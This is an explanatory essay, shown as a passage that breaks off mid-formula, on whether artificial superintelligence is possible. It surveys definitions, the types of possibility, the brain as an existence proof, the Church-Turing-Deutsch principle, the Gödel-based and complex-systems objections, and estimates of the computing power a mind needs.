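# Is superintelligence possible? The arguments, the objections and what they mean for AI risk

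## What superintelligence means, and the ways a possibility can be known

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers usually shorten it to ASI, for artificial superintelligence, and contrast it with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI), which performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Chess programs have outplayed every human for decades, but they aren't superintelligent because they can only play chess. No ASI exists today, but many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that one could exist and that people could build it. Judging that assumption requires a precise enough definition of superintelligence and some care about what "could" means.

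### How high the bar is

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and added that it could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "superintelligence" instead, including as the title of his 2014 book. His definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), covers any mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom leaves open what such a mind runs on and whether it has any inner experience.

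The word "virtually" is needed because a machine that beats humans at literally everything is logically impossible. Two people who play tic-tac-toe perfectly will always draw, for example, and no intellect can improve on perfect play. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, avoids this problem by requiring the machine to be, in every domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. A task's headroom is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance, which is zero for tic-tac-toe. Superintelligence is an interesting idea only if a great many other tasks have plenty of headroom.

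Definitions of superintelligence also differ on which humans the machine has to beat. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises the literature, with some justification, for often using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and proposes the best human brains as the standard for superintelligence. But a large company or a research field can do things that no single brain can. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, therefore compare ASI with an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. With twenty thousand experts, for example, it would have to beat the result of 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

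The definition needs a cutoff year for the technology people can use, though the choice of 2010 looks arbitrary. People become more capable as their tools improve, and without a cutoff they could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also consider a higher bar, on which a system counts as ASI once a large group of humans working with it adds almost nothing to its performance. They decide against it, partly because it encourages the mistaken conclusion that people would then have no role. People would still be needed to get outputs from the system that people find worthwhile.

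Nobody could stage this contest, especially across virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues themselves list measuring general intelligence beyond the human range with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem. Their threshold is therefore more useful for defining what the argument is about than for recognising an ASI.

Other definitions require much less. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), which lays out a step-by-step case that superhuman AI is possible, defines it as any set of AI systems that together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some. An argument that establishes this possibility may be far too weak to show that AI could meet the DeepMind standard. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether superintelligence is possible could come from this difference in definitions.

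### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, so it can solve problems that people in practice cannot, much as people can solve problems that chimpanzees cannot.

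These forms are good at different things. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. Groups do better on work that divides into parts, and they bring a variety of knowledge that a single mind may lack.

The evidence for each form differs too. Firms and scientific fields are familiar examples of collective intelligence, and we can ask how their output changes as they grow. Nobody has observed a human-level mind that runs at a different speed, but engineers know a lot about how fast signals travel in nerves and circuits, and can reason from that. The evidence is least clear for quality. We have no example of a mind above the human range, so we can only compare typical humans with other animals or with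 people who lack one particular faculty, such as those who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise unimpaired.

The DeepMind bar shows why the distinction between the forms matters. Two hundred thousand copies of a human-level expert, running for a year at human speed, put in the required 200,000 person-years. If the problem splits into independent parts, that many copies might be enough. If each step has to wait for the one before it, ten years of steps take ten years however many copies there are, and only a mind that is faster or needs fewer steps can finish early. Doubting that any mind could think *better* than a human one is therefore not yet a reason to doubt ASI, because speed and number together might suffice. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could in time develop the others. If he is right, showing that one of them is possible would largely show that all three are.

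### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that superintelligence is possible might mean only that the idea contains no contradiction. This is logical possibility, which Rochelle's *Possibility* describes as constrained only by the laws of logic. It is a very weak standard. Dragons meet it, and so does superintelligence once its definition makes an exception for games like tic-tac-toe.

They might instead mean that the laws of nature allow superintelligence to exist. Physical possibility is a stronger claim than the absence of contradiction. A message that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but current physics rules it out. The term "physical possibility" can still be confusing because people use it both for what is possible in theory and for what technology can achieve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* points out.

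This report calls the technological sense of possibility "feasibility". Something is feasible if people, or the machines they build, could bring it about with resources they could obtain. Rochelle ties technical possibility to the current state of human achievement. On that reading, ASI is impossible today because nobody knows how to make it, but the same was true of every invention before it was invented. Feasibility also covers what people could achieve in the future.

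Something can be physically possible without being feasible. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes. This is physically possible, because it just happened at Niagara, but people might never be able to make it happen again. No one has a usable description of where all the water was, and even with one, a tiny error in the starting state would soon produce a different waterfall. Superintelligence might also be physically possible but infeasible, so showing that no law of physics forbids it does not show that anyone can build it.

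A further claim is that ASI is likely by some date. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, an entry in the online list of predictions Boys Who Cried AI, correctly marks this forecast as wrong. The failure is evidence against Good's sense of timing, but only weak evidence against feasibility and almost none against physical possibility.

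Each of the four claims implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. Whatever people will build by 2040 is feasible, whatever is feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. An enthusiast who has shown that superintelligence is physically possible therefore still has to show that it is feasible, and a sceptic who has refuted a predicted timeline has not refuted the other three claims.

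### Three kinds of support

Powered flight is a useful case for examining how anyone could know that a thing is possible before it exists. In 1902, the year before the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, whether powered flight was possible was still an open question, and all the relevant kinds of evidence were available.

The simplest way to know that flight was possible was demonstration, which means pointing to an instance. Crows proved that an object heavier than air could keep itself up under its own power. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an existence proof. It is conclusive for what it covers, but it may cover less than one would like. The heaviest flying birds weigh around twenty kilograms and are made of muscle and feathers, so in 1902 no living thing had shown that a machine of wood and cloth with a petrol engine could carry a grown man.

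Derivation can reach further. It starts from theory and works out what must follow, whether or not an instance exists. In modern notation, the lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ *ρ v*² *S C*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing that moves twice as fast can hold up four times the weight. An engineer could work out from this, together with a similar formula for drag, how powerful and how light an engine would have to be to carry a man, without waiting for a man-sized bird to turn up. A derivation is only as good as what goes into it, however. A constant that engineers of the time used in their version of the formula was too high by about half, and the Wrights' gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than the brothers had calculated. They had to build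 a wind tunnel and measure for themselves.

Extrapolation extends a pattern beyond the range in which it has been observed. Petrol engines got lighter for their power through the 1890s, and anyone who extended the trend would have been right to expect one light enough for an aeroplane before long. The same method would have failed for the speed of airliners, which climbed steeply from the 1930s to the 1960s. Passengers today cross the Atlantic no faster than they did in the first decades of the jet. Speeds stopped rising because of cost, noise and physics, and the record of past speeds did not show those limits.

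Still, it is hard to predict when something will happen without extrapolating. No one could have used the flight of crows or the formula for lift to work out the year in which people would fly. Forecasting the year meant guessing how quickly engines and methods of control would improve, and even good judges got it wrong. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

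### From below and from above

Genewein and colleagues sort the evidence about ASI in a related way. One approach is from below, starting with present systems and extending their trends. They estimate, for instance, that effective compute (the combined effect of better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, which over a decade would multiply it by ten billion. This extrapolation assumes that the growth continues and that more compute turns into more capability at some useful rate. They say that rate could be anything from slow to explosive. They also warn that an actual ASI might look very different from an extended version of today's systems.

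One can also set an upper bound on intelligence by working out the best that any agent could do in theory. The main example is AIXI, an agent defined mathematically so that it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. This score averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Physics sets further bounds, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

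Results of this sort are derivations, so they do not depend on any trend continuing, but it is easy to overstate what they support. AIXI is incomputable, so no physical machine can run it, and known methods of approximating it by brute force need rapidly growing amounts of compute for modest gains. An upper bound far above human performance means that theory permits much better performance than ours, but it does not show that any system can achieve it. The physical limits are also loose, and Genewein and colleagues concede that they seldom settle whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. The argument for superintelligence therefore has to bridge a wide gap between the trends and these theorems.

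### The case as a chain

The usual way across goes in four steps:

1. Human-level intelligence exists.
2. Machines can have it.
3. Humans are not at the ceiling: systems far more capable than people, whether through speed, number or quality, are physically possible.
4. People, or the machines they build, can find and build those better systems.

AI Impacts makes much the same argument. It argues that human brains show human-level intelligence is physically possible, that nobody knows of a reason to think brains are near the limit, and that machines have some intrinsic advantages. It also finds no evident reason that superhuman systems would be intractable to build in the way that a second Niagara Falls would be. It concludes that superhuman AI is very likely to be feasible and, with a further premise about economic incentives, that people will very likely create it.

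The steps have different kinds of support. The existence of human-level intelligence is a demonstration, about as secure as the example of the crow. AI Impacts bases its claim that humans are not at the ceiling partly on the absence of any known reason to think otherwise, and it admits that it has seen no careful accounting of how much room there is across tasks. Uncertainty also accumulates, so someone who gives each of the four steps a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 66 per cent. The first three steps, if they hold, establish only that superintelligence is physically possible. The fourth is needed to show that it is feasible, and none of the steps includes a date.

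## What the human brain proves about machines

The case for superintelligence starts from the claims that human-level intelligence exists and that machines can have it. The first claim supports the second because brains are physical objects that obey the same laws as everything else. Since brains produce general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out tasks of almost any kind, physical objects can produce it. This is an existence proof, like the one from crows, and it needs no theory of how brains work.

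Anyone who accepts that thinking happens in the brain should accept that a physical object can think. But this conclusion is about physical objects in general, and the only ones known to think are made of living cells. To cover computers, the argument needs one of two further premises. Either a computer can reproduce everything in the brain's behaviour that matters for intelligence, or it can run a different mechanism that also produces intelligence.

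### Which brain sets the standard

What the brain has shown is also less obvious than it looks. AI Impacts counts a system as human-level only if it matches people on virtually all tasks, and points out that no single brain does this. Nobody is a leading surgeon, translator and tax lawyer at once. Perhaps each brain has room for the knowledge of only one career. If so, a machine that could do the work of every career would have to store far more than a brain does, and it might cost far more too.

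AI Impacts therefore bases the proof on the whole human population, which can do any task as well as the most proficient person because it includes that person. AI Impacts counts only the labour of whoever does a task as its cost, not the upkeep of everyone else. That seems fair, but the proof then depends on a system of billions of brains. A single brain is enough only for a lower standard, such as doing most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person.

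*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond the individual. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Bakshi argues that people are intelligent largely because they learn from one another so accurately that knowledge builds up over generations. If so, the human example shows only that a brain with a culture around it can be intelligent. Bakshi concludes that no single advance in the design of AI systems could produce general intelligence. But people have written much of their culture down, and a machine could learn from it as a child does, so the dependence on culture doesn't settle what an intelligent system must be made of.

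Bakshi also observes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study. With only one example, it is hard to tell which of its features any intelligence must have. We therefore can't tell from the brain alone whether intelligence requires neurons.

### From brains to computers

The Church-Turing thesis does not show that the brain is computable, although many people assume it does. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put the thesis forward independently in the mid-1930s. Turing described a single programmable machine and argued that, given enough time and memory, it could carry out any algorithm, meaning any procedure that a clerk with pencil and paper could follow step by step without insight. The thesis is about these procedures, not about physical systems such as brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the versions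 that extend it to physics and cognitive science are modern reimaginings that transform the original.

Even if the brain is a mechanism and Turing machines can carry out every algorithm, it does not follow that Turing machines can simulate the mind, because the brain's mechanism might not be an algorithm. Jack Copeland named this mistaken inference the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be its earliest example in the work of John von Neumann.

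Closing the gap requires a claim about physics, which the physicist David Deutsch supplied in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). His claim, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system on which experiments are possible. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable to anyone who prepares their inputs and measures their outputs, including the probabilities of different results. The computer must also work by finite means, so only a finite part of it changes at each step, according to a finite rule. A brain is a physical system on which experiments are possible, so if the principle is true, some program would answer questions as a given brain would.

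Deutsch realised that an ordinary digital computer can't meet this standard in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a digital machine has possible inputs. He proposed a quantum computer instead and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. An ordinary computer can still compute every function on the whole numbers that a quantum computer can, although the quantum computer may be much faster.

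*The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (Nielsen, 2015) explains why people usually adopt a more modest version, in which the computer can be a quantum computer and the simulation only has to be accurate to within any chosen margin of error. As of 2015, nobody had derived even this version from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows all of those laws. Physicists have not worked out how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, for example, so it is unclear whether a computer could simulate a black hole evaporating.

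This matters less for brains than it might seem. A brain is warm, wet and light, and physicists don't need quantum gravity to describe such things. An approximation should also be good enough, because brains are noisy. Molecules jostle, synapses fail to transmit, and people can still think with a fever or after a cup of coffee, so intelligence can't depend on the twentieth decimal place of some voltage.

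The principle is still a conjecture. Deutsch compares its status to that of the third law of thermodynamics. No single experiment could refute it directly, but it would fall if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He sees nothing paradoxical in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can. Nobody has found one, which is decent evidence for the principle but doesn't derive it. So Deutsch overstates the case when he writes, in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. He also adds the condition that the computer has enough time and memory, so a program that took a million years to do a simple task would satisfy the principle, though nobody would call it human-level.

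Another way to argue from brains to computers is to claim that brains literally compute. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, takes this view seriously because genuine computing systems can be built in virtually any medium. If thinking is computing, silicon should work as well as cells. But Maley warns that without empirical criteria for which physical systems compute, whether the brain is one of them remains a matter of perspective.

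The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle has the advantage of not requiring the claim that the brain computes. Meteorologists simulate thunderstorms without supposing that thunderstorms compute. A simulated mathematician who proves a theorem has given us a real proof, even though a simulated thunderstorm produces no real rain, so simulated thinking is real as far as performance is concerned. Whether it would be conscious is a hard question.

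### Whether intelligence could arise another way

Critics of the existence proof object that a thing's existence doesn't show that it could have come about another way. Human brains exist because evolution produced a species whose members grow them. It doesn't follow that anyone could grow one in a vat, let alone that software could do what a brain does. Computers can't perfectly predict even a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another.

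The critic's logic is right. AI Impacts makes a similar concession, noting that people already create human brains by having children, and that this doesn't obviously imply they could create human-level intelligence in any other form. The critic can fairly ask for outside evidence that the existence proof extends to machines.

The pendulum, however, is a poor example. A simulated double pendulum soon departs from the real one because tiny errors in the starting position grow, but it still swings the way double pendulums do. Likewise, a simulation of a particular woman's brain might soon stop matching what she actually says, but it could still say things she might just as well have said. Such a simulation would be as intelligent as she is, even though it couldn't reliably predict her.

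The products of thinking, such as answers, plans, proofs and instructions to muscles, can be equally good whatever produced them. Pocket calculators, for example, do arithmetic without resembling a brain. Spider silk is different because its value lies in the material, so its existence doesn't guarantee that a chemist can make something as good from other ingredients. AI Impacts adds that AI systems already recognise images and write human-like language at some level of performance, and that it would be somewhat surprising if reaching the human level on such tasks took methods so different as to be impossible. AI Impacts presents this as only a weak suggestion, which is about right because it extrapolates from what machines do now to what they don't yet do.

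### Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers and scientists claim to have proved that no computer could match the human mind. Their argument starts from a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. A formal system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic.

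For this system, *S*, Gödel constructed a sentence *G* which amounts to the claim that *S* does not prove *G*. If *S* did prove *G*, then *G* would be false, and Gödel showed that *S* would then be inconsistent. So if *S* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) used this to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has a definite number of types of operation, so someone could in principle write out its workings as a formal system. The arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of that system, and its own *G* is not among them. Yet a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true, so that person is not that machine. Adding *G* to the machine's axioms would make a different machine with a different *G*. Lucas argues that even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences for ever would have a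 Gödel sentence of its own.

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if *S* is consistent, then *G* is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as a logician can. To assert *G* itself, the logician has to know that *S* is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if human mathematicians are such a system, they can't prove their own consistency either, and they have no advantage over the machine. Lucas admits that there is "no absolute proof" that the machine is consistent.

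The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reviews his answers. He says that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove every statement. He also suggests that thinking requires us to assume our own consistency. Neither answer is enough, because our reasoning could contain a hidden inconsistency that nobody has used to prove anything absurd, and having to assume something doesn't make it true.

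The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the formal system behind a human mind, if there is one, might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. People could then be machines without ever being able to identify the sentence that their own system cannot prove. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help construct it, but nobody has seen such a system, so he could only hope that their help would be enough.

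The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument and, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), tried to strengthen it. Suppose a formal system *F* captures everything that a mathematician can establish. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So she knows that *F* is sound, and that *F*′, which is *F* plus the statement that *F* captures everything she can establish, is sound too. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ can't prove that sentence, and on the supposition she can establish only what *F*′ can. This is a contradiction, so no such *F* exists.

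David Chalmers argued that Penrose's argument is weakest where it assumes a mathematician can know her own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians have sometimes shared a mistake for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the error only in 1890. Penrose answers that such mistakes can be corrected and that only "unassailable" truths count, but he gives no clear test for which truths those are, and Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable before Heawood found the error.

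Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. The theorem doesn't establish which is true. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly favoured the first, but that would be Gödel's opinion about minds, not something he proved.

Even if Lucas is right, very little follows about superintelligence. He grants that a machine could outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he calls the question it would fail on niggling and even trivial. A system that far exceeded people at virtually every cognitive task except asserting its own Gödel sentence would still be superintelligent. The exception matters to Lucas because he wants to show that minds and machines are not the same, and any difference is enough to show that.

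Penrose's physics would matter more if it were right. He believes that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and that understanding it requires new physics that no computer can simulate. If so, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false for the brain, the case on which the existence proof depends. But critics doubt that delicate quantum effects could influence neurons at the temperature of a living brain, and Penrose's main reason for looking for such effects was the Gödel argument. Even if he were right, the brain would still be a physical object, though engineers would have to build devices that used the new physics because ordinary computers would not be enough.

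### The argument from complex systems

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes a more recent objection that doesn't rely on Gödel. It defends the claim of their 2022 book that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith think the mind is entirely physical, but they argue that a human being is a complex system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. Since computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, they conclude that no amount of computing will reproduce the behaviour of a system for which nobody can obtain an adequate model.

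The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for some quantity *X*, if the average of *X* over one very long history is the same as its average over all possible histories:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* → ∞.

Rolling a die is an ergodic process. Someone who rolls a die six thousand times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will six thousand people who each roll once. In a non-ergodic process, one person's average over time can be very different from the average across many people.

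Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is

√0.9 ≈ 0.95,

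a loss of about 5 per cent. Suppose that everyone starts with £100 and plays a hundred rounds. The average over all players is then about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50 pence left. A few people with astonishing luck hold nearly all the money.

Training adjusts a machine-learning system until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The theory guarantees that the system will also do well on new cases *if* they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

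Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, but the chances in each round never change. A system that watched a few hundred rounds could learn the two multipliers and their odds, and then work out that steady play leads to ruin. Landgrebe and Smith see part of this problem and reply that the simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That may be so, but then their argument depends on irregularity rather than non-ergodicity, and they need to show that the world is irregular enough to defeat any learner. Nor does the lack of a guarantee that a learner will succeed mean that it is certain to fail.

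A bigger difficulty is that building an intelligent machine doesn't obviously require a model of a brain. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without a model of a bird, and programmers built chess machines that beat every grandmaster without equations describing a grandmaster's brain. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Landgrebe and Smith cite the way intoxication and illness disrupt thought as evidence that intelligence needs the entire system to function. This shows that human intelligence depends on the parts that are disrupted, but other kinds of intelligence may not need them, just as electric cars don't need the spark plugs that petrol cars do.

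Landgrebe and Smith could answer that even if nobody needs a model of the brain, the machine needs a model of its environment, which is just as complex. But humans live in the same environment, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They call this ability intelligence. If people rely on partial and approximate models of the world, such models are good enough, and machines can have them too. If people manage without any model, a model isn't necessary. In both cases a finite physical system copes with a non-ergodic world, and Landgrebe and Smith would still need to explain what stops another one from doing the same.

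Part of their answer is that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the unconscious skill that guides much of what people do. This is a fair worry about systems that learn from a fixed stock of text, but a weaker one about machines that act, observe the results and keep learning, which is roughly how children pick up practical skills.

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two theoretical arguments against their view. One appeals to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it. They rightly answer that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find that network, and they question whether intelligent behaviour is a fixed function.

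The other argument relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Critics correctly point out that the principle is a conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require the exact laws and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This objection would defeat a plan to copy a particular brain particle by particle. But a brain keeps working after a night's sleep or a minor blow to the head, so it can't depend on the precise state of every particle, and a human embryo grows a brain without anyone specifying where the particles go.

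Finally, they object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so could not predict an open environment. But the original brain also has only one history and can't predict its environment, and it is intelligent.

They also say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known, and they accept that simulation may be possible in principle. If so, "mathematically impossible" is the wrong term for their conclusion. They dispute the feasibility of human-level machines but not their physical possibility. Their separate criticism of AI benchmarks doesn't change this, since they accept that flawed tests are no evidence of impossibility.

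### How far the proof reaches

The existence of people shows that matter can be as intelligent as people are. The further claim that digital computers can be as intelligent is well supported, but it rests on a conjecture about physics and on the fact that other mechanisms already do some of what the brain does. Calling both claims together an existence proof overstates how certain the second one is.

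The human brain runs on about twenty watts, so general intelligence at human speed doesn't inherently take much power. But this doesn't show whether a computer could come anywhere near that figure.

The proof's most important limit is that it stops at the human level. AI Impacts' version goes beyond any individual because it counts the whole population, and a single system with everyone's best skills would outclass every person alive. But those skills are spread among billions of separate brains, and it is a further step to say that one machine could hold them all at a reasonable cost.

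The human brain also doesn't prove that general intelligence could come with the features that make people worry about AI, or show what it could achieve with them. An engineer could copy a program a million times, run it faster or rewrite it, but nobody can do any of this to a brain.

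## How far machines could exceed the brain in speed, number and size

The simplest argument for superintelligence is that software as capable as a human expert would need only faster and more plentiful hardware to become superintelligent. On faster machines it would think faster, and on more machines there would be more copies of it. With enough of both, the result would be a speed or collective superintelligence, even if no copy ever had a thought that a person couldn't have had. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI.

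The argument assumes the software will exist, so it can't show that anyone will write it. It is appealing because the rest concerns signals, heat and memory, which engineers understand much better than they understand thinking.

### Brains and machines compared

Brains evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines. AI Impacts mentions the size of a head that a mother can give birth to, and the energy a brain uses. Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that energy was the tighter constraint. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks her gut couldn't extract enough nutrients if brains were any bigger. Engineers, however, can build a computer the size of a warehouse and connect it to a power station.

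| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Processor clocks tick about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second for light |
| Size | About 1.4 litres | A warehouse or more |
| Power | About 20 watts | Many megawatts |
| Endurance | Tires within hours, declines over decades | Runs continuously, with replaceable parts |

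AI Impacts takes the first two comparisons from Bostrom, who puts the machine ahead by factors of about ten million and a million. We can't infer from these ratios how much faster a machine could think. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others between firings, while a processor completes only a small step, such as adding two numbers, in each clock tick. If neurons fire 200 times a second, a 2-gigahertz processor ticks ten million times per firing. Software that needed 10,000 ticks to do what the brain does in that interval would run at a thousand times human speed, and software that needed all ten million would run at human speed. Nobody has written such software, so we don't know how many ticks it would need.

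Faster signals would also allow a machine to be much larger than a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in a glass fibre covers about 300 kilometres in that time, so signals could cross a machine as wide as a small country as quickly as they cross a brain.

### How much computing a mind needs

Whether present hardware could run even one human-level mind depends on how much computing power such a mind needs. Joseph Carlsmith studied this question in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, drawing on conversations with more than thirty experts. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

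Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. As a rough example, a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. If each synapse passes on one signal a second and each signal takes ten operations to model, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He also considers scaling up from artificial systems that already imitate part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, but trusts this method less because it is unclear how typical those parts are.

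He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a program that works differently from the brain might need less.

A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and uses roughly a kilowatt once we include its cooling and support. The uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate therefore makes an enormous difference to the argument:

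| FLOP/s per mind | Minds that a million chips could run | Power per mind |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 100 million | 10 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 1 kilowatt |
| 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 100 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 1 | 1 gigawatt |

If the middle estimates are right, a large company could already afford the hardware for a collective superintelligence, though it wouldn't know what software to run on it. If the highest are right, it could barely afford the hardware for one mind. Jacob Cannell gives a figure close to the second row in the discussion of his essay *Brain Efficiency*, where he suggests that a thousand GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI) could run a thousand brain-sized systems at about a kilowatt each. That is around fifty times the power a brain uses, but at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each system would cost less than $900 a year.

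These figures assume that memory keeps up with arithmetic, as Carlsmith points out, but often it doesn't. Suppose the software is a neural network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each taking up one byte, and it has to read all of them at each step. Hardware that reads 100 trillion bytes a second then allows only a hundred steps a second, however fast it can multiply. But many copies can share each reading because they use the same parameters, so on such hardware it is cheaper to run a thousand copies than to make one copy a thousand times faster.

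### What copying adds

It takes about thirty years to produce a surgeon and another thirty to produce the next, whereas software can be trained once and then copied. Carlsmith notes that training a machine-learning system takes far more computing than running it afterwards. The hardware used for training can therefore run many copies of the finished system. Suppose that training a human-level system takes 10²⁷ operations over a hundred days, which requires hardware capable of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the finished system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, the developer can use the same hardware to run around 100,000 copies the day after training ends.

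The DeepMind bar for ASI came to 200,000 person-years of work, done in about one year instead of ten. At a kilowatt each, 200,000 copies of an AI would need 200 megawatts, which is within the range of large data centres. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and the work can be divided among the copies, power alone doesn't rule out meeting that bar.

Genewein and colleagues list further advantages of digital minds, which can take in and put out information faster, hold more in working memory, and move from one computer to another. An operator can copy a system's memories along with its program, so a copy of an experienced engineer would have the same experience. Copies can also share what they learn afterwards. Each surgeon has to practise a technique to master it, but identical neural networks can average the adjustments each has made, so that all of them benefit from the practice of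 each. All of these advantages grow as computers improve.

Some points on the list may favour the brain. Genewein and colleagues concede that analogue hardware might use less energy than digital chips, and the brain is closer to analogue hardware. They also cite Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people think in deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without that limit might never have to learn to think this way, though systems trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions anyway.

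### What physics allows

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. As Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) puts the principle, erasing one bit takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

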